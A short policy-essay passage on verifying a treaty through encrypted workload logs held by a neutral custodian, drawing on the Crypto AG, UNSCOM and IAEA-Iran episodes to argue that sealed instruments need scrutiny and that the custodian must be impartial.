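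However, encryption has to cover the right things. A treaty that required governments to trust a sealed machine without opening it would repeat the mistake of Crypto AG's customers, who also believed that their messages were unreadable. UNSCOM's antennas show that instruments need as much scrutiny as archives. The custodian also has to release some conclusion, however short, or the verifying state gets nothing from the treaty.

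Neutrality still matters when the data is encrypted, because someone has to judge whether one government's tip justifies a request to examine another's records, and whether a failed check looks like a fault or an evasion. Iran's complaint about Israeli intelligence concerns this kind of judgment. A custodian that could not read any workload logs would face the same complaint if it acted faster on American tips than on Chinese ones.
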